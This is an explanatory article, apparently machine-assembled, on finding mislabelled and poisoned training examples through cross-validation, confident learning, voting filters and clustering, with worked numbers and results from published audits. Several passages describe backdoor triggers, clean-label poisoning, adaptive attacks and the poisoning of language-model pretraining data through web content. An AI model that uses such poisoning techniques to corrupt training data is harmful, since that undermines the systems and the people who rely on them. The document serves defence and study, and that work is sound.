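# Cross-validation and clustering as ways to find bad examples in training data

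## What is a whole-dataset search for bad training examples?

A machine-learning model learns from a training set, a collection of examples such as photographs or web pages. In many training sets, each example also has a label, such as "cat" or "spam", that is meant to give the right answer. Some examples may be bad because an annotator mislabelled them, for instance by calling a cat a dog, or because someone added them to corrupt the model. A whole-dataset search looks for bad examples using global methods, which judge each example by its relation to the rest of the dataset. The two main families are cross-validation, which trains models on part of the data and tests them on the rest, and clustering, which groups examples by similarity. Removing the suspicious examples before training the final model is called sanitization.

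A local check, by contrast, inspects one example at a time, as a keyword filter does, or a person reading documents one after another. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous biology out of training text, tested a two-stage local check in which a blocklist flagged every document with two or more blocked terms and a trained classifier then reviewed the flagged documents. Compared with the blocklist alone, adding the review spared more harmless documents but let more harmful ones through. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) required its blocklist to catch all 230 documents in a hand-labelled sample that showed intelligent non-human beings in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the training data. Because that sample guided the blocklist's design, catching all 230 is weak evidence about how well the list works on other documents. Both filters still suit their job,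 because the content they are meant to remove appears within individual documents.

Some bad examples can be found only by comparing them with the rest of the dataset. For example, a dataset might contain 100 photographs labelled "cat" and 100 labelled "dog", and one of the cat photographs might have a small yellow square in the bottom corner. A reviewer who opened only that file would see a correctly labelled cat and perhaps a photo agency's logo, and would pass it. Comparing all 200 photographs might show that eight of the cat photographs have the same square in the same corner and none of the dog photographs do. A model trained on this dataset may learn that a yellow square means "cat", and later classify a dog with a yellow square as a cat. Comparison also helps reviewers find honest mistakes. At a quick look, a reviewer would accept the label "cat" on a blurred picture of something fluffy,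 but not after seeing four sharper pictures of the same animal labelled "dog".

Statisticians make a similar distinction. *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) separates point anomalies, which are single observations that an analyst can call odd in isolation, from collective anomalies, which are sets of normal observations that are abnormal together. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives the example of fake accounts on a social network, which can each look as normal as a real account but are linked to one another unusually densely. Some point anomalies can't be identified in isolation either. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) gives the example of a single cat image in a set of dog images, which is odd only because the other images show dogs.

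A person can compare 200 photographs by eye. Language models train on datasets "beyond what humans can scrutinize" (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026), so comparing their examples requires algorithms.

### Four kinds of bad example

The most ordinary kind of bad example is a mislabeled one, such as a good photograph with the wrong label. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, note that such errors appear even in widely used benchmarks.

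Outliers are examples unlike most of the others. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) formally defines anomalies as the points $x$ where $p^+(x) \le \tau$, where $p^+$ is the probability density of normal data and $\tau$ is a small threshold. An outlier may be an error, such as a faulty measurement, or it may be among the most useful examples in the set, such as the record of a patient who survived a cancer for an unusually long time. Some researchers therefore use "anomaly" only for an example from a different source (a dog among cats) and "outlier" for a rare but genuine case (a LaPerm, an uncommon breed of cat). Ruff and colleagues drop the distinction because essentially the same methods detect both. This is a problem for anyone cleaning a dataset of cats, who would want to remove the dog but keep the LaPerm.

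The other two kinds are deliberate. A poisoned example is one that somebody added or altered to change what the model learns. Some attackers want to make the model perform badly overall. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an early attack on spam filters in which attackers added training emails that were labelled as spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject legitimate mail. Flipping labels can do similar damage, though NIST adds that it may take a large percentage of poisoned examples. This kind of damage is easy to notice because the model's measured accuracy drops.

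The fourth kind of poison barely changes overall accuracy. It either changes the prediction for a few chosen inputs or plants a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a 2017 demonstration in which a small yellow sticker made an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. The poisoned images had wrong labels, which a human inspector would probably notice, according to the survey. Later attackers used clean-label poison, in which the label matches the visible content, as with the eight cats. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples to work. This helps a global method slightly, because it has more poisoned examples to compare.

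Accidental errors tend to be unrelated to one another, while planted examples tend to share a feature, a label or both, because they are all meant to push the model in one direction. If annotators mislabel 2% of the 200 photographs through slips of the mouse, the four wrong labels will have nothing in common. But if yellow squares had landed on eight photographs at random, the chance of all eight being cats would be about 1 in 300. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) mentions a real case of planted examples that shared both a feature and a label, in which a group of extremists uploaded pictures of portable ovens on wheels under an antisemitic tag to corrupt Google's image search.

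But a shared pattern is evidence of a common cause, which may be innocent. A cat shelter might stamp its photographs with a yellow square, or a badly worded instruction might lead a whole team of annotators to make the same error. An attacker can also make the planted examples look unrelated. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for image-and-text data, calls quality and malicious influence on training "different targets". A poor photograph can be harmless, and a poisoned one can be sharp and correctly labelled.

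### Cross-validation, clustering and representations

Cross-validation began as a way to estimate how well a model will do on new data. It also helps find bad examples because it gives every item a held-out prediction, meaning a prediction from a model that did not train on that item. *Computing Out-of-Sample Predicted Probabilities with Cross-Validation*, part of the documentation for the label-checking tool Cleanlab, describes the procedure. The user splits the data into K parts, called folds, and trains K separate copies of the model, each on all the folds but one. Each copy then predicts labels for the fold it did not train on. With K = 5 and the 200 photographs, each fold holds 40. The first copy trains on folds 2 to 5 and predicts fold 1, the second trains on folds 1, 3, 4 and 5 and predicts fold 2, and so on. After five rounds, every photograph has one held-out prediction. Cleanlab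 recommends keeping the class proportions equal across folds, which here means 20 cats and 20 dogs in each.

Holding pictures out matters because a model can memorise its training data. A copy trained on the blurred fluffy animal with the label "cat" may repeat "cat" with high confidence, while a copy trained on the sharper pictures of the same animal, but not on the blurred one, may give "dog" a probability of 90%. That prediction conflicts with the given label, so the picture is worth checking, and label-error detectors build on conflicts like this. This takes K rounds of training instead of one. The eight cats with yellow squares would probably pass the test, since they are cats and are labelled as cats.

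Clustering divides examples into groups by similarity, without anyone defining the groups in advance. It does not depend on the labels being wrong. In k-means, one of the simplest methods, the user chooses the number of groups, k, and a starting centre for each. The algorithm then repeatedly assigns every point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points.

Suppose each photograph is represented by two numbers, and five photographs are at A (1, 1), B (2, 1), C (1, 3), D (8, 8) and E (8, 9). Let k be 2, and suppose the centres start in poor positions, on A and B.

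1. C is 2.0 away from A and 2.2 from B, so it joins A. D and E are both a little closer to B than to A, so they join B. The centres move to the averages: (1, 2) for A and C, and (6, 6) for B, D and E.
2. B is now 1.4 from the first centre and 6.4 from the second, so it switches. D and E stay. The centres move to about (1.3, 1.7) and (8, 8.5).
3. No point changes group, and the algorithm stops with A, B and C in one cluster and D and E in the other.

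Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the points and their centres,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in S_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2,$$

where $S_j$ is the j-th group and $\mu_j$ its centre. The procedure therefore always comes to a stop, though a different start might have led to a better grouping. It also splits the data into two groups whenever k is 2, including data with no groups in it. A split alone is no sign of poison.

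The results of searching a set of photographs depend on which numbers represent each one. Raw pixel values are the obvious choice and sometimes work. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) tested its own attack against agglomerative clustering, which starts with every example in its own group and repeatedly merges similar groups. The method found the planted images because they resembled one another pixel by pixel, but the paper acknowledges that small shifts in colour or position would have hidden the cluster. Pixel values are also an unreliable guide to content. Ruff and colleagues point out that a dog can be closer in pixel values to a cat with similar fur than cats of different breeds are to each other.

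Most global methods therefore compare representations. A neural network turns an image, layer by layer, into a list of numbers, called the image's representation, which the last layer uses to choose a label. In a well-trained network, images of two cats of different breeds get similar representations even when their pixels have little in common. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) cites earlier work in which classical outlier tests, applied directly to the data, failed to separate poisoned from clean examples. Later defences instead cluster the representations inside a trained model. The drawback is that someone must first train the network, often on the suspect data itself.

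### What each side knows and controls

A claim that a method "finds poisoned examples" means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker and the defender can each do. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) uses a typical one. The attacker poisons a fraction of the training examples and may change their labels. The defender chooses and trains the model, can inspect all the training data and the trained model's internals, and has a small set of examples from every class that are known to be clean.

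Real defenders often have less to work with. Cinà and colleagues list four things a defender may or may not have: the training data, a separate clean set, control over the training procedure, and access to the model's parameters. A company that pays an untrusted contractor to train its model may never see the data the contractor used, in which case it has nothing to search. Some defences have more unusual requirements. *De-Pois* (2021) points out that an earlier method, TRIM, requires the defender to know in advance what share of the data is poisoned, which the attacker controls. *De-Pois* itself assumes the defender has some trusted data.

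Researchers usually assume the attacker controls only a small part of the dataset. What counts as small varies, and Cinà and colleagues put anything up to 10% of the training set in their lowest band. An attacker may not need to break in to add examples, because many websites publish material from outsiders. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* traces how such material could pass through web crawling and filtering into a language model's training data. Attackers also differ in whether they can set labels and in what they know. NIST calls an attack black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about the system, white-box if the attacker knows everything, and gray-box in between. White-box knowledge can include the defence itself, and an attack designed with that knowledge is called adaptive. Adaptive attacks are a demanding but fair test, because sanitization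 relies on poisoned examples differing from ordinary ones, and an adaptive attacker tries to remove that difference. According to NIST, sanitization works better when poisoned examples make up a relatively large fraction of the data, and worse against stealthy attacks.

### Recall, precision and the false positive rate

Three numbers describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of bad examples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad. The false positive rate is the share of good examples that it flags. Because bad examples are usually rare, a filter can have high recall and a low false positive rate but still have poor precision.

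Suppose that 500 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, and that a filter has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Clean | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,440 | 97,560 | 100,000 |

The filter flags 2,440 examples, of which 450 are poisoned, so its precision is about 18%, and someone reviewing them by hand would find about four clean examples for every poisoned one. Deleting all the flagged examples without review would remove 1,990 clean ones. These are unlikely to be a random sample, because unusual but genuine examples are the most likely to look suspicious.

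In general, with recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and a poisoned share $\pi$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

If the attacker plants 50 examples instead of 500 and the filter performs equally well, precision falls to about 2%. With the original 500, reaching 90% precision would require lowering the false positive rate from 2% to about 0.05%.

Fifty poisoned examples also remain in the training set, and recall does not measure whether they are enough for the attack to work. To test this for a backdoor, researchers train a model on the filtered data and record the attack success rate, which is the share of trigger-carrying inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

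Published filters vary widely on these measures. *SAGE* (2026) compared several on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with 250 poisoned images mixed in. Under one attack, the SAGE filter removed an average of 187 images per run over 20 runs, of which 126 were poisoned, giving a recall of about 50% and a precision of about 67%. A rival filter, EPIC, removed roughly 40,000 images but caught only about 87 of the 250 poisoned ones, a precision of about 0.2%. SAGE's own developers ran the comparison, and their filter starts from a few examples already verified as poisoned, which many defenders can't count on having.

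## How does cross-validation find mislabelled examples?

A held-out prediction can serve as a vote on an example's label. Brodley and Friedl (1996), in *Identifying and Eliminating Mislabeled Training Instances*, used such votes to build a filter while working on land-cover maps from satellite data. Their 1999 article, *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, tested the filter on four more kinds of data. The idea came from regression, where a statistician can check a suspect point by fitting the line without it and measuring how far the point lies from the line.

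The filter works in four steps:

1. Choose several learning algorithms. Brodley and Friedl used three. A decision tree sorts examples by a series of questions about their features. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training example. A linear machine computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest score.
2. Use cross-validation to get a held-out prediction for every example from each algorithm. Brodley and Friedl used four folds.
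3. Record a vote against an example's label whenever a classifier predicts a different one.
4. Discard the examples with too many votes against them, and train the final model on the rest.

A majority filter discards an example when more than half of the classifiers predict a different label, and a consensus filter discards it only when all of them do. If the decision tree and the nearest-neighbour classifier predict "dog" for the blurred fluffy animal labelled "cat", but the linear machine predicts "cat", the majority filter discards the picture and the consensus filter keeps it. Using different algorithms helps because each fits some correctly labelled examples badly, whereas a wrong label should conflict with the predictions of all of them.

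### Tests on five datasets

Brodley and Friedl chose data that people often mislabel. They used 3,398 land-cover locations, 690 credit-card applications, 2,310 patches from photographs of outdoor scenes, and 2,056 patches from photographs of country roads. They also used weather records for 3,833 days in part of Australia, each labelled with a bush-fire severity from 1 (no fire) to 8. Land-cover labels, for example, are so uncertain that three existing world maps agreed on only about 20% of the Earth's land surface.

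To know which labels were wrong, the researchers corrupted some themselves. They asked experts which classes people tend to confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland, and swapped labels at random between those classes at rates of 5% to 40%. Only some classes were included, so a rate of 30% changed about 12% to 37% of all labels, depending on the dataset. They tested the final models on a separate tenth of the data, whose labels they had not changed.

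The table gives the accuracy at the 30% rate, in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset (final classifier) | No added errors, no filter | 30% rate, no filter | 30% rate, majority filter | 30% rate, consensus filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover (nearest neighbour) | 87.3 | 71.9 | 80.2 | 77.8 |
| Credit (linear machine) | 83.5 | 73.5 | 75.3 | 77.9 |
| Scenes (nearest neighbour) | 96.2 | 80.3 | 92.7 | 90.2 |
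| Roads (decision tree) | 80.0 | 66.2 | 78.3 | 77.3 |
| Fire severity (decision tree) | 62.0 | 60.8 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Brodley and Friedl conclude that filtering significantly improves accuracy when up to 30% of labels are wrong. On the scene and road data, it recovered most of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. The gains on the credit data were small enough to be due to chance. At 40%, the consensus filter did slightly worse than no filter on the credit data, though accuracy still improved on the land-cover, scene and road data. Accuracy on the fire data also rose by about ten points, but only because the filter had deleted nearly all the examples of fires.

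Filtering a dataset that is already fairly clean can lower accuracy. On the scene data with no added errors, the majority filter reduced accuracy from 96.2% to 94.6%.

On land cover at the 30% rate, filtering the training data improved accuracy more than letting several classifiers vote on each new input. Voting without filtering raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.9%. Training one classifier on the filtered data gave 80.2%, and combining filtering with voting gave 82.0%.

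### Majority or consensus?

A consensus filter loses fewer good examples, and a majority filter catches more bad ones. The size of the difference is easy to work out if the classifiers make their mistakes independently. Let $p$ be the chance that one classifier votes against a given label. With $m$ classifiers, the two filters discard the example with probability

$$P_{\text{consensus}} = p^m, \qquad P_{\text{majority}} = \sum_{j > m/2} \binom{m}{j} p^j (1-p)^{m-j}.$$

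Suppose three classifiers each independently reject a good label 10% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time. The consensus filter discards $0.1^3$ = 0.1% of the good labels and $0.8^3$ = 51% of the bad ones. The majority filter discards $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3$ = 2.8% of the good labels and $3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 + 0.8^3$ = 90% of the bad ones.

In a dataset of 10,000 labels, of which 500 are wrong, that would mean:

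| Filter | Good labels discarded | Bad labels discarded | Bad labels kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 950 | 400 | 100 | 30% |
| Majority of three | 266 | 448 | 52 | 63% |
| Consensus of three | about 10 | 256 | 244 | 96% |

Under these assumptions, the majority filter discards fewer good examples than a single classifier and also keeps fewer mislabelled ones. The consensus filter discards almost no good examples but keeps nearly half of the mislabelled ones. Brodley and Friedl therefore recommend consensus when data are scarce and majority voting when data are plentiful. In their tests, majority filters did better on average, which suggests that keeping a mislabelled example did more harm on those datasets than discarding a good one.

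In practice, classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, because they train on the same wrong labels and find the same unusual but correct examples hard. On the land-cover data at the 5% rate, the nearest-neighbour classifier rejected 18% of the good labels. Three independent classifiers with that error rate would all reject a good label about 0.6% of the time, but the three classifiers tested did so 6% of the time. Some of those rejections may have been right, because Brodley and Friedl counted every label they had not altered as good, and the original data probably contained errors.

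In the extreme case, all three classifiers make their mistakes on exactly the same examples. Both filters then discard 10% of the good labels and 80% of the bad ones, just as a single classifier would.

The filters also get worse as errors become more common, since they learn from the data they are supposed to clean. On land cover, the consensus filter caught 86% of the corrupted labels at the 5% rate and only 34% at the 40% rate. The share caught by the majority filter fell from 95% to 63%.

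### Confident learning

A simple vote ignores how high a probability each classifier gives its answer, so one that gives "dog" 51% counts against the label "cat" as much as one that gives "dog" 99%. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) proposes a method that uses the probabilities and adjusts for classes where the model's probabilities are generally too high or too low. The method, which Cleanlab implements, needs only the given labels and one model's held-out probabilities for every example, so it works with any classifier that produces probabilities.

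Write $\hat p_j(x)$ for the held-out probability that the model gives to class $j$ for example $x$, and $n_j$ for the number of examples whose given label is $j$. The method first computes a threshold for each class,

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \,:\, \text{given label } j} \hat p_j(x),$$

which is the average probability that the model gives to "cat" for photographs labelled "cat", and likewise for every other class.

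Next it estimates each example's label as the most probable class among those whose probability reaches their own threshold. If no class reaches its threshold, the example isn't counted. Each entry $C_{ij}$ of the count matrix $C$ is the number of examples with given label $i$ and estimated label $j$. Examples counted on the diagonal have labels that look right, and those counted off the diagonal are suspected of being mislabelled.

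Because some examples stay out of the count, the method scales each row up to the full size of its class. With $n$ examples altogether, the estimated share of the dataset that has given label $i$ and true label $j$ is

$$\hat Q_{ij} = \frac{n_i}{n} \cdot \frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}}.$$

Adding up the entries with $i \neq j$ gives an estimate of the overall share of wrong labels.

Suppose the thresholds for the set of 100 photographs labelled "cat" and 100 labelled "dog" are 0.75 for cats and 0.85 for dogs. A model that did not train on the picture of the blurred animal gives it 0.90 for "dog" and 0.10 for "cat". Only "dog" reaches its threshold, so the estimated label is "dog", and the picture adds one to the cell for "given cat, estimated dog". A second picture labelled "cat" gets 0.55 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". Neither class reaches its threshold, so this picture is not counted, although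 a simple vote would have labelled it "dog".

Suppose the full count is as follows.

| Given label | Estimated cat | Estimated dog | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 57 | 3 | 40 |
| Dog | 1 | 49 | 50 |

Of the 60 counted photographs labelled "cat", 3 look like dogs, which scales up to 5 out of 100. Of the 50 counted photographs labelled "dog", 1 looks like a cat, which scales up to 2 out of 100. The method therefore estimates that 7 of the 200 labels are wrong.

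One version of the method then flags the four photographs in the off-diagonal cells. Another ranks all 200 photographs by margin, lowest first, and flags the first seven. The margin is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. The blurred animal has a margin of 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, so it would be near the top of the list. The second picture has a margin of −0.10 and may or may not be among the first seven.

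Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. The model's probabilities may contain errors, as long as no error moves a probability across its threshold. Each label must also be more likely to go to an example of its own class than to an example of any other. The most demanding assumption is that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class, not on the particular example. For instance, an annotator may label leopards as jaguars more often than as bathtubs, but every leopard must have the same chance of being labelled a jaguar.

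Artificial errors usually satisfy this assumption. When Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they flipped labels at random, at rates that depended on the class. Training on the cleaned data produced better models than seven rival approaches to learning from wrong labels. Brodley and Friedl also swapped labels at random within their chosen classes. Real annotators are more likely to mislabel a leopard half hidden behind a tree than one in plain view, so their errors depend on the image as well as the class.

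### Audits of real labels

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), the best-known test on real errors, applied confident learning to ten widely used datasets. When a dataset had a separate test set, the researchers usually trained a model on the training data and then fine-tuned it on the test set by cross-validation, so that every test example had a held-out prediction.

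Five paid workers then compared each flagged example with typical examples of its given class and of the class the model predicted. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers thought it applied. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked only a random sample of the flagged examples.

| Dataset | Content | Flags checked | Confirmed wrong | Share confirmed |
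|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 2,360 | 458 | 19% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| QuickDraw | doodles | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 88% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
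| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 73% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 275 | 90% |

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. From these checks, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in the ten datasets were wrong. The results showed that even standard test sets contain many errors, and that deleting flagged examples without a human check would, on some datasets, remove several good examples for every bad one.

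The workers saw only flagged examples, so their checks could not show how many errors the method had missed. For ImageNet, the researchers had experts examine one random unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes and one random flagged image from each of the 934 classes with flagged images. The experts spent over a minute on each image, compared with about five seconds for the paid workers. They judged the label wrong for 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones.

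Flagged images were therefore more likely to be mislabelled, but 89% of the images were not flagged. These rates imply that the method caught only about a quarter of ImageNet's wrong labels, and that the true error rate was closer to 20% than to the 6% that the workers had confirmed. In more than half of the missed cases, the experts thought that both the given label and the model's preferred alternative applied, so many of these were not plain mistakes.

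In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) could measure the misses directly because their team had inspected every item. RVL-CDIP is a standard benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against US tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as "letter", "memo" and "invoice". The original release did not define the categories, so the team first wrote criteria for them. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking each page against the criteria, and the project lead reviewed every page they marked as wrong or doubtful. Several annotators independently labelled a sample, and their agreement was substantial but far from perfect (Fleiss's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is complete agreement).

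In the test split of 40,000 pages, the review found 4,317 wrong labels and 402 that it could not settle. Larson and Leach count both as wrong, which is 11.8% of the labels. They then ran confident learning with the probabilities from eleven models. It estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, depending on the model. At Cleanlab's default settings, it flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, and 40% to 57% of its flags were correct.

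A simpler rule, flagging every page whose predicted category differed from its label, found 23.5% to 38.4% of the wrong labels, with a precision of 38% to 53%. Compared with this rule, the thresholds of confident learning gave slightly higher precision but considerably lower recall on these pages.

Ranking the pages by label quality was more useful than estimating the overall error rate. Larson and Leach found that between 34.5% and 40.0% of the 4,719 pages with the lowest label-quality scores had wrong labels, about three times the rate in a random sample. Those pages are a good place to start for an auditor who can't check every page. The estimated error rate of 2.0% would mislead an auditor into thinking the dataset was nearly clean.

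This was not strictly a test of cross-validation, because nobody divided the test pages into folds. The models had trained on RVL-CDIP's separate training split of 320,000 pages, so their predictions for the test pages were already held out. Larson and Leach did not try the method on the training split, where it would have required cross-validation. It would probably have had the same problem there, because they found that the errors recur in the same direction in every split, and any folds cut from the data would share them.

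Duplicates may also have contributed. Larson and Leach found that 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training split. If both copies have the same wrong label, a model can learn the error from one and repeat it for the other. The same could happen between folds, so anyone running cross-validation should put copies of the same item in the same fold. But duplicates can't be the main explanation, because the method found only 12% of the errors in the "letter" category, which has the most wrong labels and relatively few duplicates.

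### Errors that the model learns

Cross-validation can find a wrong label when most similar examples are labelled correctly. Suppose annotators label ten of 100 memos "letter" by misclicking. A model trained on the other folds has mostly seen similar pages labelled "memo", so it predicts "memo" for the mislabelled pages, and the mismatch between the prediction and the recorded label reveals the error.

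Now suppose the ten mislabelled pages are memos typed on company letterhead, and the annotators label every page with a letterhead as a letter. Each fold contains a few of these memos. A model trained on the other folds learns that letterhead means "letter" and predicts "letter" for the held-out memos. The predictions match the wrong labels, so cross-validation doesn't flag them. It can miss planted examples for the same reason, if the ones in the training folds teach the model to predict the wrong labels of the ones held out.

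The voting filter and confident learning share this weakness. Adding more classifiers does not help if they all learn the same rule, and a high threshold does not prevent mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. The errors also violate confident learning's central assumption, because the risk of a wrong label depends on what the page looks like.

RVL-CDIP's errors follow such patterns. The reviewers found a better category for 3,878 pages labelled "letter", and 84% of those pages were memos. In the test split, about 31% of the "letter" labels were wrong or unsettled, but confident learning flagged fewer than 6% of all the pages labelled "letter". It did better on résumés, where it found 32% of the few errors.

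Comparing predictions with labels can miss errors that follow a consistent pattern. The archive contains placeholder pages that read "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", most of which are labelled "advertisement". The test split has 54 of them, and none belongs in any of the 16 categories. Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 pages. This matched the existing label on 43 pages, so the comparison didn't reveal those errors. The other 11 stood out only because they had different labels.

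On RVL-CDIP, confident learning found errors with a known correction only about as often as errors without one. Pages for which no correct category exists therefore don't seem to be the main reason it failed there.

A more accurate model does not always find more wrong labels, because it may reproduce the annotators' habits more faithfully. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven models on the original labels, produced the lowest estimate of the error rate and found the fewest wrong labels. But higher accuracy did not consistently go with finding fewer errors across the other ten models, and the least accurate model was also among the worst at finding them.

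The 2021 audit found a similar effect in ImageNet. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 existing models on the images whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet-large ranked first when they scored it against the original wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The choice of images may have influenced the ranking, since another ResNet had suggested each corrected label.

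### Ambiguous items and rare correct examples

Some examples have no single right label. A scanned page may meet the criteria for both "form" and "questionnaire", and Larson and Leach put 1.5% of RVL-CDIP in this group. Classes may also overlap. Confident learning estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures labelled "projectile" should be labelled "missile", but a missile is a kind of projectile. In such cases the model's predicted label can be as good as the given one, and a conflict between them is better evidence of a poorly defined category than of an annotator's mistake. Discarding these examples would make the dataset look cleaner but leave the definitions of the categories unsettled.

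People also disagree about these items, which limits how precisely anyone can score a detector. The experts who examined ImageNet initially agreed on 77% of the images and had to discuss the rest. A published recall or precision figure depends partly on how the reviewers resolved these disagreements.

Rare examples cause the opposite problem to systematic errors: cross-validation can flag them even though their labels are correct, because the rest of the data gives the model too little support for those labels. The false alarms in the 2021 audit included a photograph of an aeroplane taken from inside the cockpit and a close-up of one part of an antique sewing machine. Both labels were correct, but few other pictures in their classes looked similar. A LaPerm in a set of ordinary cats could be flagged for the same reason.

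Confident learning's thresholds partly protect small classes, since a class that is generally difficult for the model gets a lower threshold. They don't protect an unusual member of a large class, which has to meet the same threshold as every other example with its label. Brodley and Friedl hoped that consensus voting would protect exceptions, because at least one of several different algorithms might learn the exception and vote to keep it.

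This went badly on their fire data. The training set contained an average of 2,481 days without a fire and 972 days with one. Before the researchers had added any errors, the majority filter discarded about 95% of the fire days, leaving 49. It kept practically none of the 16 days in the two most severe classes. The consensus filter also discarded almost all the fire days, because the three algorithms largely agreed in rejecting them.

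Brodley and Friedl suggested that either the weather measurements were not enough to tell one severity from another, or the severity labels were too subjective to learn. Some of the discarded labels may therefore have been wrong by a grade or two. But they thought it highly unlikely that anyone would have recorded a fire on a day without one, so most of the discarded days probably did have fires.

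Measured accuracy nevertheless rose, from 62.0% to 70.6% for the decision tree. About 70% of the test days had no fire, so a model that almost always predicts "no fire" is right on most of them. The researchers discovered the loss when they compared the number of examples in each class before and after filtering, which takes a minute and needs no verified labels.

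## Can held-out testing expose deliberate poison?

Cross-validation can miss planted examples when the training folds contain similar ones, just as it misses systematic labelling errors. One way to avoid this is to train each model on so little of the data that most of the training sets contain no poison. Another is to add a suspicious example to a small training set and measure how much worse the resulting model performs.

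### Micro-models for network traffic

An anomaly sensor learns what normal traffic to a server looks like and raises an alert when something unusual arrives. Its training data are unlabeled, and real traffic usually contains some attacks. If the sensor trains on packets (small units of network data) from an attack, it learns to treat them as normal and raises no alert when similar ones arrive later.

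In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues proposed cleaning the traffic with micro-models, sensors that each train on a short slice of time. They expected any one attack to be concentrated in a few hours, as when a computer worm spreads quickly and administrators then contain it. Most micro-models would therefore not have trained on that attack and would classify it as abnormal.

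The method has four steps:

1. Divide the traffic into $N$ slices of equal length and train one micro-model on each.
2. Test every packet in a further batch of training traffic with all the micro-models. Let $L_i(P)$ be 1 if micro-model $i$ finds packet $P$ abnormal, and 0 if it finds the packet normal.
3. Give each packet a voting score,
$$\text{score}(P) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_i(P)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i},$$
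where the weights $w_i$ are either all equal or proportional to the number of packets in each slice.
4. Keep the packets whose score is at most a threshold $V$, and train the final sensor on them.

With equal weights, the score is the share of micro-models that find the packet abnormal. If an attack has poisoned a share $N_p$ of the micro-models, its packets can score no higher than $1 - N_p$. The threshold must be lower than that, so the method requires

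$$1 - V > N_p.$$

Suppose there are 100 slices and the threshold is 0.5. An attack that appears in 3 slices poisons 3 micro-models, and the other 97 label it abnormal. Its score is 0.97, so the method removes it. An attack that appears in 60 slices gets a score of 0.40, so the method keeps it and the final sensor learns to accept it.

Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would remove the second attack too. But it would also remove any harmless packet that more than 35 micro-models flagged as unusual, such as a request that customers make only at the end of the month. In the experiments, the best thresholds for one sensor were between 0.15 and 0.45.

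Brodley and Friedl's voting filter trained different algorithms on the same data, so a systematic error could mislead all of them. Micro-models use one algorithm on separate parts of the data, so a short attack affects only a few voters. Later researchers added mathematical guarantees to voting among models trained on separate parts of a dataset.

Cretu and colleagues tested the method on 500 hours of real traffic to three servers, about four million packets in all. They trained 100 micro-models, each on a three-hour slice of the first 300 hours. They used the micro-models to clean the next 100 hours and tested the final sensor on the last 100. They then swapped the two 100-hour periods and averaged the results. For two existing sensors, Anagram and Payl, the table shows the share of attack packets detected and the share of other packets that set off false alarms.

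| Sensor and server | Detected, no cleaning | Detected, after cleaning | False alarms, no cleaning | False alarms, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 76.8% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
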